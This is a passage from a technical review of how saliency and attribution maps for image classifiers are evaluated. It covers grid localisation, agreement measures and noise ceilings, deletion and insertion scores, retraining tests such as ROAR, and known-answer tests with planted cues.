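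4. **Apply any further processing to both maps.** *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values, smooths the maps and scales them to their 99th percentile. Scaling doesn't change a ranking, but the other two steps can.

### Layers and smoothing

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, showed how much such preparation can matter. They joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, using only photographs the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They then took a map for one of the four classes and computed the share of its positive scores that fell in that class's quarter of the grid. This localisation score is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for a uniform one.

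When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the pixels, as is usual, positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but it normally works on the last convolutional layer and so explains only the end of the network. They therefore treated the earlier layers as preprocessing and applied all the methods to the same layer. At the last convolutional layer, the two gradient methods localised about as well as Grad-CAM, while Grad-CAM localised poorly when applied to the pixels. So if Grad-CAM matches a reference better than Integrated Gradients does, the reason may be the layer rather than the method. Running Integrated Gradients at the last convolutional layer is an easy way to check.

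They also blurred the pixel-level maps and checked whether the blurred maps did well on the same pictures where Grad-CAM at the last layer did well. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of localisation scores. The grid images were 448 pixels wide.

| Map and network | No blur | 33 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
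| Integrated Gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports a similar rise for Integrated Gradients on the deeper VGG19, from 0.3 to 0.78. Much of the apparent disagreement between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM was therefore fine-grained noise.

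These figures compare one localisation score per picture, not the maps themselves. A correlation of 0.80 means the two methods tend to succeed and fail on the same pictures, but they could still highlight different parts of the object within the correct quarter. The best blur was more than a quarter as wide as the image. A study that picks the width with the highest agreement will overstate how well the methods agree. It is safer to fix the width in advance, for instance at the size of the reference map's cells.

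Blurring hardly helped gradient times input on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause. It re-centres the values inside the network, which they argue makes the sign of each pixel's contribution close to random. They also found no systematic improvement from blurring on a VGG network with batch normalisation. The same processing can therefore help a method on one network but not on another.

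RISE localised poorly at every layer in both studies, which used 1,000 masks. Rao and colleagues blame the random masks, because a pixel outside the correct quarter gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels inside that quarter. The localisation score may also be partly responsible. Suppose the mean when included is 0.6 throughout the correct quarter and 0.4 everywhere else. The raw map scores 0.6/1.8, or 0.33, only slightly above the 0.25 a flat map would score. If the other three quarters have no effect, the average output is also 0.4, and subtracting it raises the score to 1. If the studies used the original RISE formula, some of RISE's poor result came from a constant that carries no information about location.

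### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues (2022) set out agreement measures based on interviews about what data scientists regard as disagreement. Aswani and Shetty (2024) used several of these measures in *Explainable News Summarization* to compare explanations of machine-written summaries.

Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, compares the positions of all $n$ regions in the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between region $i$'s two positions, then

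$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked regions that the two maps have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared region only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both. For these three measures, Krishna and colleagues rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of regions that the two maps put in the same order.

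Suppose the reference ranks five regions A, B, C, D, E, and the other explanation ranks them B, A, C, E, D, with all scores positive. Four regions differ by one place each, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the ten pairs, only A–B and D–E are reversed. The last column of the table gives the average result for an explanation that ranks the regions at random.

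| Measure | Result | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.4 |
| Top-2 rank agreement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Top-2 sign agreement | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A paper could report perfect agreement or total disagreement between these two maps, depending on the measure. The top-2 overlap shows whether both maps rank the same two regions highest. It is not enough to support a claim that the network relied mainly on A, because it ignores the order of the two regions, and the second explanation puts B first.

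The overlap also depends on $k$. In this example, it is 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 1 as $k$ goes from 1 to 5. The 0.75 is the lowest overlap possible at $k = 4$, because any two sets of four regions out of five share at least three. A random ranking has an average overlap of $k/n$, and a study should report that figure beside its own. Small numbers of regions are a problem for correlations too. Of the 120 possible orders of five regions, eight have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the reference, so a random ranking would reach that level about 7% of the time.

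With many regions, rank correlation has the opposite fault. Two maps of a 7 by 7 grid might rank the five cells that matter identically but put the other 44, which have no effect, in random order. Their expected rank correlation is only 0.28, because the 44 irrelevant cells dominate the sum. Selvaraju and colleagues' figure of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and the occlusion map could therefore reflect good agreement about a few important regions or weak agreement everywhere. Also reporting a top-$k$ overlap, with $k$ fixed in advance, helps to distinguish these cases.

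Chance agreement can also make a remedy for disagreement look effective. Aswani and Shetty compared four explanation methods on 500 articles from each of two news collections and found that the methods disagreed substantially about which sentences mattered. They then divided each article into segments, explained a summary of each segment separately, and found much less disagreement. But a segment has fewer sentences than an article, so if $k$ stays the same, even random rankings overlap more in their top $k$. The output being explained also changes, because the model summarises a segment instead of the whole article.

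### How often explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% of them said they regularly came across conflicting explanations. The team then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

COMPAS, the dataset with the fewest features, uses seven features to describe each criminal defendant. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, so two explanations of the same prediction could be closer to opposite than to identical. The top-5 overlap is less informative for this dataset because two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random rankings share 71% of their top five on average. Krishna and colleagues counted an overlap below 75% as a non-trivial disagreement,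 so their threshold is only just above chance.

The methods disagreed more on news text. Rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273 for LIME and 0.113 for KernelSHAP. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. A word that moves from third to fourth place counts as a complete miss, so Krishna and colleagues overstate the difference when they read this as disagreement about more than 90% of those words. Randomly ranking the words in a text of average length, about 44 words, would score only about 0.02.

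For photographs, Krishna and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC. LIME and KernelSHAP scored segments that annotators had drawn, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.90. The gradient methods scored pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement between methods may depend heavily on how finely the image is divided.

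This comparison can't establish that, because the methods change along with the regions. LIME and KernelSHAP are both linear fits and differ mainly in the weights. Integrated Gradients, unlike SmoothGrad, multiplies its gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. That difference can be positive or negative, so it can change the ranking even where the two gradients are identical. The COMPAS results fit this explanation, since the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two groups was weaker. Pooling the pixel scores over LIME's segments would have separated the effect of the regions from that of the methods.

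The team also asked 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, to choose between pairs of COMPAS explanations selected to disagree strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons for choosing concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that the explanation better matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. In 23% of cases, the reason was that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

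Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements between explanations. Seven of the 14 resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five described no clear way to resolve them. Only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity to the model. A masking reference would let these practitioners test an explanation rather than rely on its reputation, provided they know how much agreement with the reference is possible.

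### The ceiling set by noise

A noisy reference limits the agreement that any explanation can achieve, including a perfect one. Suppose each reference map is the exact map plus random error, and the errors in two independent maps are unrelated. If the exact scores have variance $\sigma_T^2$ across regions and the error has variance $\sigma_E^2$, two reference maps correlate at

$$r=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

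This correlation is the reference's reliability. The exact map has no error of its own, so its correlation with either reference is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}}=\sqrt r$$

If two independent reference maps correlate at 0.6, the exact map would correlate with either of them at about 0.77. An explanation that scores 0.5 against this reference reaches 65% of the possible agreement. The explanation may be noisy too, as SmoothGrad and LIME are. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) gives the ceiling for two noisy measurements as $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their reliabilities. If the explanation's reliability is 0.8, the ceiling in this example falls to 0.69.

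*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes two common ways of estimating reliability, both of which work with the batches from the stability check. One correlates the averages of two halves of the data, corrects the result for the smaller amount of data in each half, and repeats this over several random splits. The other subtracts the noise from the total variance. For a reference map, this gives

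$$r = 1-\frac{\text{average squared standard error of a region}}{\text{variance of the scores across regions}}$$

If the scores have a variance of 0.0010 across regions and the average squared standard error is 0.0004, the reliability is 0.6.

Leaving out the correction for half-sized samples makes an explanation look better than it is. A reference with a reliability of 0.6 has half-maps that correlate at about 0.43. Using 0.43 as the reliability would give a ceiling of 0.66 and credit the explanation that scored 0.5 with 76% of the possible agreement. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which measures the effects of individual attention components, uses uncorrected half-sample figures and warns that its adjusted correlations are only a diagnostic. It classes an effect as reliable if the halves correlate at 0.6 or more. Below 0.3, it classes the effect as unresolvable and does not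 accept a low correlation as evidence that two quantities are unrelated. The same rule suits saliency maps, because dividing a small correlation by a small and uncertain ceiling can produce almost any number.

The ceiling is also valid only if the errors in the two maps are independent. A LIME map computed from the same masks as a RISE reference shares some of its sampling error, so their correlation can exceed the ceiling. Using separately drawn masks for each method prevents this. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation but only approximate for rank correlation, and it accounts only for random error. If the filling distorts every reference map in the same way, the maps will correlate well and the ceiling will be high, even though the reference is wrong.

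Noise doesn't explain every low correlation. The sliding occlusion window uses no random masks, so sampling error in the reference can't explain the correlation of 0.254 that Selvaraju and colleagues reported. Re Depaolini and Hasson checked for noise in networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They trained each architecture ten times, compared its ten maps with one another, and averaged them before comparing architectures. For most of the architectures that predicted authenticity well, the maps were similar across training runs. Agreement between architectures was still generally weak, so the differences between the stable ones were mostly not due to noise.

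A correlation also needs a baseline, and zero is usually too low for photographs. Objects tend to be near the centre, so two maps may agree simply because both highlight the middle. Comparing each explanation with the reference map of a different photograph measures this effect. If the correct pairs correlate at 0.5 and the mismatched pairs at 0.3, much of the agreement does not depend on the particular photograph. If a perfect map would correlate at 0.77, the explanation has achieved 0.2 of the possible 0.47 improvement over the mismatched pairs.

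## Scoring explanations by removing what they rank highest

A comparison with a reference map can be no better than the map itself. Deletion and insertion scores don't need a reference map, but they depend, as the map does, on what replaces the removed pixels and which model output is measured. Many studies nonetheless treat them as a neutral measure of which explanation is most faithful.

### How the scores work

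To compute a deletion score:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest to the lowest value in the explanation's map.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the replacement value, one small batch at a time, and record the probability after each batch until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

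A low score is good, because it means the output fell early. An insertion score starts from a fully hidden image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. If $D_i$ is the set of regions still visible after $i$ of the $d$ regions have gone, the deletion score is

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{v(D_{i-1})+v(D_i)}{2}$$

In the earlier photograph of two dogs, the output is 0.9 if dog A or dog B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and the lead C has no effect. The output starts at 0.9 for the intact photograph, and removing A, B and C in that order gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging the outputs before and after each removal gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the deletion score is the mean of these three values, 0.50.

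| Order | Output during deletion | Deletion | Output during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

An explanation that ranks the lead between the two dogs still gets the top insertion score, because one dog is enough to restore the output. The mistake lowers its deletion score, but an explanation that ranks the lead above both dogs gets the same deletion score. A study that reports only one of the two scores can therefore miss an obvious error.

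Neither score has a fixed scale. The best possible deletion score is 0.50 for the dogs but 0.23 for the bicycle, where the network's output drops sharply as soon as one wheel is removed. Averaged over all six orders, a random ranking scores 0.68 for the dogs and 0.32 for the bicycle, so a random ranking of the bicycle scores better than a perfect ranking of the dogs. Deletion scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of the same network on the same pictures, and they mean little without a random ranking's score for comparison.

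If the deletion and insertion tests fill in missing parts of the image the same way, restoring parts in the order A, B, C produces the same images as removing them in the order C, B, A, but in reverse. An explanation's insertion score therefore equals the deletion score of its reversed ranking, and a random ranking has the same expected score on both tests.

### RISE on its own test

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two scores in this form in the same paper as RISE, and reported these results on ImageNet:

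| Method | ResNet50: deletion | ResNet50: insertion | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE scores best in every column, but its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 is only 0.003, about as much as its own score varied between three runs. RISE also used 8,000 masks on ResNet50, compared with 1,000 samples for LIME.

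The paper describes the values as better for ResNet50 and calls this intuitive because ResNet50 is the more accurate classifier. The insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but the deletion scores are worse for all four methods. ResNet50's probabilities seem to stay higher when part of the image is missing, which raises both scores regardless of the explanation. This is another reason not to compare scores between networks.

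RISE has a more basic advantage in the deletion test because both set pixels to zero and record the class probability. If zeros disturb the network in some unusual way, the same error affects both the map and the test. In the brain scan described earlier, a RISE map made with black pixels would tend to rank irrelevant patches highly, and a deletion test that also used black would give the map a better score for doing so.

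The test is only partly circular. RISE averages over random half-hidden pictures, while deletion follows a single path from the intact picture to the empty one, so a good RISE map need not give the best path. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred picture, and RISE still won even though it had not used blurring as its filling. On photographs of industrial parts, RISE lost to Grad-CAM on three of four networks even though the test used RISE's own filling. Because that test favours RISE, the losses are stronger evidence than wins would have been.

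A method could also optimise the deletion score directly. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wang and Wang that does this. The resulting removal orders change the prediction as much as possible, but they no longer serve an explanation's purpose of describing how the model behaves. A perfect deletion score would therefore not prove that a map is faithful.

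### The filling picks the winner

*Back to the Baseline* measures how much these rankings depend on what fills the removed pixels. The experiments cover more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet50, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fillings: zeros, a random colour, two kinds of noise, three average colours, two ways of shuffling pixels and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies. On the ResNet50, the ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly from one filling to the next, while the ranking by insertion score was much steadier. On a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was less steady than on the ResNet50.

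A linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, shows the cause. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so removing pixels in decreasing order of $w_i x_i$ gives the lowest deletion score. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline, occlusion and RISE all rank pixels by this product, and the paper proves that all four are optimal when removed pixels are set to zero. (The printed proof drops a minus sign, but the result holds.) The plain gradient ranks pixels by $w_i$ alone, which usually gives a different order.

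According to a second proposition, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal when pixels are removed by adding random noise between 0 and 1. As printed, this is backwards. The noise adds 0.5 to a pixel on average, which changes the output by $0.5\,w_i$. Starting with the largest weights therefore raises the output fastest and gives the worst deletion score, so the best order starts with the smallest weights.

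The experiments also differ from the proof in that they replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. Replacing pixel $i$ changes the output by $w_i(0.5-x_i)$ on average, so the best order ranks pixels by $w_i(x_i-0.5)$, as Integrated Gradients does with a mid-grey baseline.

The earlier model $f=3x_1+x_2$ outputs 2.1 at the point (0.4, 0.9). The table gives the expected deletion score for each of the two possible removal orders.

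| What happens to a removed pixel | $x_1$ first | $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero replaces it | 0.975 | 1.125 |
| Noise between 0 and 1 replaces it | 2.225 | 1.875 |
| Noise between 0 and 1 is added to it | 3.35 | 2.85 |

The plain gradient is (3, 1) and gradient times input is (1.2, 0.9), so both rank $x_1$ first. They look most faithful when removed features are filled with zeros, but not when they are filled with either kind of noise. The paper's main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction. Even in a linear model, where every method works exactly as intended, the choice of filling determines which method looks most faithful.

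### Is insertion more reliable?

Insertion ranks explanations more consistently than deletion does across fillings, but *Back to the Baseline* argues that this is not a reason to prefer it. The paper measures how unusual each edited picture is by the distance between the network's internal features for that picture and for the most similar training image. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve comes from unusual pictures, while most of the area under the deletion curve comes from nearly normal ones. Insertion starts from a picture with no real content, so it favors the explanation that gets the network out of that state soonest. Its rankings may agree across fillings because they all measure this recovery.

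The paper infers that deletion could be reliable with a good enough filling. This is too generous, because where the area under the curve accumulates does not show what determined the score. Suppose the output drops from 0.9 to zero once a tenth of the picture is gone, simply because the network no longer recognises the picture. Almost all of the area then comes from the first tenth, where the pictures are nearly intact, but the score is low only because the output was zero for the strange pictures that followed.

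As a remedy, the paper proposes making a separate filling for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that produces only zeros in the network's second-to-last layer, leaving the final layer no evidence to use. This filling was better than the others at removing information while keeping the pictures normal. The comparison favours it, though, because the paper measures lost information by how far the class scores shrink, and an image with no activity in that layer shrinks them almost by design. Making the filling requires access to the network's internals. Because each network gets a different filling, the method is better suited to comparing explanations within a network than between networks.

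Blücher and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the problem with the symmetric relevance gain, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Pihlgren and Främling used the same kind of difference to score RISE variants. A random ranking has an expected gain of zero, so no separate control is needed. The subtraction also cancels any effect of the filling that depends only on how much of the picture is hidden.

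Effects that depend on which pixels are hidden do not cancel. In the two-pixel example, ranking $x_1$ first gives a combined score of +0.15 when the filling is zero and −0.35 when it is noise. *Back to the Baseline* computed the combined score for 12 methods and 10 fillings and found that their ranking still changed with the filling. It suggests that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because they had not tested fillings that remove information thoroughly.

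### The wafer audit

Jia and colleagues used deletion to compare combinations of network and explanation method. They hypothesized that an explanation is more faithful when it is computed from the quantities the network uses to reach its decision, as Attention Rollout is in a transformer with global attention. On semiconductor wafer maps, averaged over three training runs, Attention Rollout scored 0.211 on ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM scored 0.432 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid, and 0.495 and 0.525 on two convolutional networks.

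The RISE scores described earlier came from one training run of each network. The table shows them alongside two other checks on the same runs, a random order and a deletion test that fills the deleted areas with blur.

| Network and its usual explanation | Usual, zeros | Random, zeros | RISE, zeros | Usual, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
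| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

RISE produced pixel rankings that score about 0.1 on every network. This supports the earlier conclusion that most of the gap came from the usual explanations, even if RISE is not faithful. The random column also shows that Grad-CAM was hardly better than chance on the ResNet18 and worse on the DenseNet121.

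Grad-CAM could have failed because of its coarse grid, its use of gradients, or both, and comparing it with RISE does not show which. On wafer maps 64 pixels wide, Swin-Tiny's last layer has only 2 by 2 cells, while RISE used an 8 by 8 grid. On the ResNet18, Grad-CAM placed nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer. Averaging each RISE map over the four quarters of the wafer and repeating the deletion test would show how much of RISE's advantage comes from resolution.

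A different comparison by Jia and colleagues gives better evidence for their hypothesis, because it keeps the network fixed. On ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, attention from the last layer alone 0.367, and full Attention Rollout 0.211. When they repeated the main comparison on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, the order stayed the same, so the transformer's lower accuracy does not explain its advantage.

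When the removed regions are filled with blur instead of zeros, the two transformers move from the best two places to the worst two, though the order within each pair stays the same. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects from its surroundings leaves enough of it for the network to recognise. Zero marks the background on a wafer map, but real wafers don't have background-coloured holes in the middle. The team did not run RISE with blur, so its finding that the networks differ little under a common explanation applies only to filling with zeros.

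The published scores also suggest a likely reason why RISE failed on the photographs of industrial parts. On the DenseNet121, RISE scored 0.938 on deletion and 0.937 on insertion. Both tests used zeros, so the difference between them is the combined score, and a random ranking would score about zero. On the ResNet18 the difference was only 0.019. These two networks classified each photograph as good or defective, and they apparently kept predicting "defective" whatever was hidden. Their raw RISE maps would then consist mostly of sampling noise, like those of the goldfish. Centring the scores or showing fewer cells might have fixed the maps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the grid was the only RISE setting they tested.

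### Retraining after removal

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the deletion curve falls partly because the edited pictures look strange, since removal leaves isolated pixels as well as taking information away. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to eliminate the strangeness by letting the network get used to it. Their test, Remove and Retrain or ROAR, works as follows:

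1. Compute the explanation for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation.

A control that removes pixels at random shows how much retraining matters. The original ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it in that form.

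At every level of removal and on all three datasets, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually did worse. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants, one that averages the squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients, did far better than chance.

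None of the 18 explanations tested was a masking method. Testing RISE with 8,000 masks for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training and validation images would take more than 10 billion runs of the network before any retraining. Retraining takes 25 networks per explanation on each dataset, five for each of five levels of removal.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Suppose a network recognises cars only by the road beneath them, and an explanation correctly ranks the road first. After the road is removed from every picture, the new network learns to recognise the cars themselves and stays accurate, so ROAR marks a correct explanation as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged accuracy is ambiguous when several features carry the same information. They consider a fall in accuracy stronger evidence, since the removed pixels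 were then very likely informative to the original network.

### What retraining rewards

Later work also casts doubt on the falls in accuracy. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two kinds of removal that use no information about any network. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area.

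| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing scattered pixels loses little of it, while removing a rectangle can remove a whole object, such as a bird. An explanation can therefore get a good ROAR score just because its map is smooth. Across several methods and three datasets, differences in the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

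Song and colleagues also blurred the maps before the test, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons even though blurring cannot add information about the network. They conclude that a better score is not in itself evidence of a more informative explanation. The random rectangles support this more strongly than the blurring does, because they contain no information about the network. A noisy map, by contrast, may contain a real signal that a pixel-by-pixel ranking fails to bring out, and blurring can then improve the ranking without adding information.

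Smoothness may also have helped masking methods in these tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs and found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than its own method, InputIBA. Smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap. RISE maps are smooth by construction, so they would probably have the same advantage.

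The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class. If an explanation outlines a bird perfectly, removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Rong and colleagues (2022) identified this problem and proposed Remove and Debias (ROAD), which reduces it by changing how the removed pixels are filled. ROAD still favours smooth maps. Blurring the maps improved their ROAD score in 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues.

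Cai and colleagues give another reason for the poor results of Integrated Gradients in ROAR. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first leaves pixels with large negative scores in place. Suppose a grassy field is stronger evidence for "sheep" than for "cow". The field ranks highly in pictures of sheep and is removed, but it has a negative score in pictures of cows and stays. Grass then appears only in the edited pictures of cows, so a retrained network can use it as a near-perfect sign of a cow. Pixels on the object itself can also get negative scores, because a patch that raises the cow score by 1 and the sheep score by 3 lowers the probability of "cow".

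In one example, Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, the retrained network was 6% less accurate than after random removal, which reverses the original verdict. Hooker and colleagues had already found a hint of this in a supplementary test, where squaring the scores made the basic methods perform slightly better than chance.

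Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and to retrain only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps most of the original network intact, so the tested model is closer to the one the explanation describes. However, Hooker and colleagues had found that keeping pixels does little to distinguish between explanation methods.

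Integrated Gradients scored best in all three small-scale tests by Cai and colleagues, who take this as support for their approach because there are theoretical reasons to prefer that method. But they filled the removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours it much as deletion with zeros favours RISE. They defend the choice by arguing that an explanation relative to a baseline makes sense only with that baseline. This is a reasonable way to check whether an explanation is correct for its own baseline, but it can't show that the explanation is better than one built on another baseline. A less expected result, on a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, is more convincing because Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking even though the test favoured it.

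### Choosing settings to win

With so many settings open, a researcher can make a preferred method look best without falsifying anything. *Back to the Baseline* warns that choosing the filling could be enough to do this. In an extreme case, if 15 equally good methods competed and each of 11 fillings produced an unrelated ranking, any given method would have a 53% chance of coming first with at least one filling. Real rankings are not unrelated, but the researcher can also choose between deletion and insertion, between probabilities and class scores, and between several networks.

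This can happen without any intention to mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred starting picture for insertion partly because it gave every method a higher score, and partly because a classifier can mistake an oval patch revealed on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion they rejected blur, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings, so its score doesn't drop quickly. Both decisions are defensible, and they applied them to all four methods. But the deletion test therefore used the same filling as RISE, and Brunke and colleagues later found photographs where changing the filling reversed the order of RISE and Grad-CAM.

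The best protection is to fix the settings before computing any scores. Researchers should choose fillings by testing them on the network, as described earlier, and include at least one that none of the competing methods uses. They should publish the results for every filling they tried, and call a method better in general only if it wins with all of them. They should also handle negative scores and smooth the maps in the same way for every method, or list the variants as separate entries in the comparison.

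A random ranking is a necessary control, but a weak one for smooth maps, because scattered pixels differ from a smooth map in shape as well as content. A stricter control is to score each picture with the explanation of a different picture, like the mismatched pairs used earlier for correlations. The borrowed map is as smooth as the real one but contains no information about where the evidence lies in the picture being scored. If the real RISE map beats a borrowed RISE map by much more than the real Grad-CAM map beats a borrowed Grad-CAM map, the shape of the maps is unlikely to explain the difference.

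## Testing the reference on models whose reasons are known

Deletion scores and comparisons with a reference map both evaluate an explanation against a standard that is itself uncertain. A known-answer test avoids this problem. The tester sets up a model so that only certain parts of the input can affect its answer, computes a saliency map without using that knowledge, and checks whether the map highlights those parts. The tester can check a reference map in the same way as any other explanation.

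### Planting a feature and proving that the model uses it

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in a corner of its images, so the network can detect many cancers by looking for the stamp. A tester can plant such a cue, but the network may ignore it and use the medical evidence, in which case a saliency map that leaves out the stamp would be correct.

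In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to distinguish two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge. The network classified both correctly. It still did so when shown only the small shapes, but did no better than guessing when shown only the large ones. Two images are little evidence of how often this happens, but they show that perfect accuracy doesn't reveal which of two cues a network uses. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the label. Its designers treated the background as the correct explanation, but a network trained on those pictures could also classify them by the animal alone.

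Zhou and colleagues remove the alternative by scrambling the labels before they plant the cue. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$, which is one half when $r = 0.5$. The chance that such a model gets at least $k$ of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

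With 200 test images and $p^* = 0.5$, a model would get 120 or more right by luck only about 0.3% of the time, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

The right answer also has to include places where a cue could have appeared. If only the positive images carry a watermark in one corner, the model can recognise a negative image by its empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore include every area that any of the planted changes could affect, whatever the image's class.

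They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with fully scrambled labels. The planted cue was a blur, a change in brightness or hue, pixel noise or a watermark. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of each map's absolute scores that fell in the affected area, which should be close to 100%. SHAP scored 69%, better than LIME, Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. A random map would have scored 40%, the average share of the picture that the affected area covered. The maps usually detected a watermark better than its absence. LIME's masks, for example, can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one.

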